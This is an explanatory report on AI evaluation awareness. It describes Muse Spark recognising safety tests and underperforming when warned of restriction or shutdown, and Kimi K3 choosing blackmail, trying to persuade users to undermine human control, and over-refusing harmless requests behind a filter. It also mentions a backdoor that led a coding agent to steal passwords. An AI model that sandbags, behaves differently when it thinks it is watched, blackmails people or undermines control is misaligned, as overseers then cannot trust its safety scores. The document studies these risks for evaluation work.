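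But a model that recognises a test doesn't always change what it does. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) ran eight experiments on 37 open models from seven families and found that detecting a test, behaving differently and responding to attempts at control can diverge substantially. A high detection rate is therefore a reason to check a model's safety scores, but doesn't show that they are wrong.

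### What Meta and Apollo found in Muse Spark

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage, reports on its *Scheming research* page that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed. Meta reports that in Apollo's tests the model often described scenarios as "alignment tests", sometimes named Apollo, and reasoned that it should behave well because it was in a safety evaluation.

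Meta then looked for the same thing in its own tests. A second AI model read Muse Spark's written reasoning and marked any suspicion of being tested. This appeared in an average of 17.6% of responses on public benchmarks, compared with about 1% on Meta's unpublished tests. The model may have read about the public tests during training, or the unpublished ones may have been more realistic.

Meta compared responses that mentioned a test with those that did not, to see whether suspicion of being tested changed behaviour. It reported a significant difference in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the launch decision.

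| Evaluation | Result when the model mentioned a test | Result when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench: correctly declines to answer | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv: invents details of a missing image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval: follows the higher-ranking instruction | 0.87 | 0.82 |

The model did better in all three when it mentioned a test. Suspecting a test may have improved its behaviour, but Meta warns that something else may explain both the suspicion and the better behaviour. For instance, an obviously missing image could make the model more likely to suspect a test and less likely to invent an answer.

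"Three of 20" may understate how common the effect is. Meta's table of comparisons lists only nine evaluations, and in two of those the model mentioned a test just three times. With numbers this small, a large effect could go undetected. The method also doesn't detect any awareness that the model doesn't put into words.

The evidence on dangerous capabilities is more reassuring, though incomplete. On each of Meta's chemistry and biology evaluations, at most 2.1% of Muse Spark's responses mentioned that the task might be a test. When Meta asked the model directly whether such tasks were part of a safety evaluation, its answer was yes about a third of the time. It could therefore recognise some tests without mentioning them unprompted.

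Meta also checked whether the model would deliberately underperform. When told to do so on chemistry and biology, its score fell by about 32 percentage points. When Meta only warned it that high scores could lead to restrictions or shutdown, its average score fell by 2 to 4 points, with a significant drop on two of six tests. Apollo found clearer underperformance when it told the model exactly how the scores would affect deployment, but could not determine from its results whether awareness was the cause.

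Meta acknowledges that a sufficiently capable model could adjust its answers to make the whole evaluation look credible, and that behavioural tests alone can't rule this out. Apollo Research (2026) expects the problem to grow, because more capable models should be better at hiding their awareness of being tested.

### The Anzen audit of Kimi K3

*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, Anzen Research, 2026) reports even more evaluation awareness in an open-weight model. Agarwal gave Kimi K3 scenarios from Anthropic's published "agentic misalignment" test, in which the model could blackmail someone, leak information or let someone die.

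Agarwal read 100 of the model's reasoning records, and in every one the model explicitly stated that the scenario was a test. It named the exact test in 42 of them and Anthropic in 53. This suggests that Kimi K3 recognised a particular published test, perhaps from its training data, so the audit is weak evidence of how well the model would recognise an unfamiliar one.

The count itself is also uncertain. Two AI judges found awareness in 93 and 73 of the same records, and agreed on 69. Agarwal attributes the gap to the judges seeing only the first 6,000 characters of each record. But one person did all the human marking and marked every record as aware, so it is unclear how reliably they would have recognised one that wasn't. All the tests used a single message and no tools.

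Awareness of being tested didn't guarantee good behaviour. In a version without the written reasoning, Kimi K3 mentioned a test in 91% of the blackmail scenarios and still chose blackmail in 22% to 26%, depending on the grader. In the scenario about letting someone die, it mentioned a test 98% of the time and never took the harmful action. A reviewer therefore can't discard the responses that mention a test and treat the rest as a sample of normal behaviour.

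### Differences between the tested and the deployed model

Agarwal's results also depended heavily on how the model ran. The audit compared Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service with the published weights running on another company's servers.

| Measure | Moonshot's service, reasoning on, with filter | Other host, reasoning off, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chose blackmail | 4% | 22–26% |
| Honesty score (higher is better) | 0.94 | 0.51 |
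| Refused harmless requests | 70% | 4% |
| Tried to persuade users to undermine human control | 7% | 95% |

The 70% refusal rate largely reflects Moonshot's filter, which returned empty replies to many harmless prompts. Someone who saw only the first column would think the model was honest and overcautious. The host, the filter and the reasoning setting all changed at once, so the audit can't show which of them caused the other differences. It does show that a score for "Kimi K3" can be badly wrong for a user with a different set-up.

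Even small changes to a model, such as a later checkpoint or a compressed build, can matter. For example, if a program compresses the weights by rounding them to one decimal place, 0.34 becomes 0.3 and 0.36 becomes 0.4, so a gap of 0.02 grows to 0.1. Most of these changes will probably have little effect, but a reviewer who tested only the original file can't know which ones matter.

Giving a model new tools can turn a harmless fault into a dangerous one. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor made a coding agent download and run a program that stole passwords. In a chat window with no tools, the same model could only have written out the command. A new system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, can also bring out behaviour that reviewers never saw. In the Jane Street contest, a short line about the year made one model stop protecting stored passwords, although nobody had planted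 that behaviour.

Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Three compressed builds, two reasoning settings, five sets of tools and 20 system prompts give 600 combinations. Running 100,000 tests on each would take 60 million in total, and still wouldn't cover versions that people fine-tune later.

The developer of an open-weight model also has trouble knowing which combinations matter, because it can't see how people use their copies. A company that adopts the model knows its own tools, instructions and users, so it can test the exact system it plans to run and retest it after every change.
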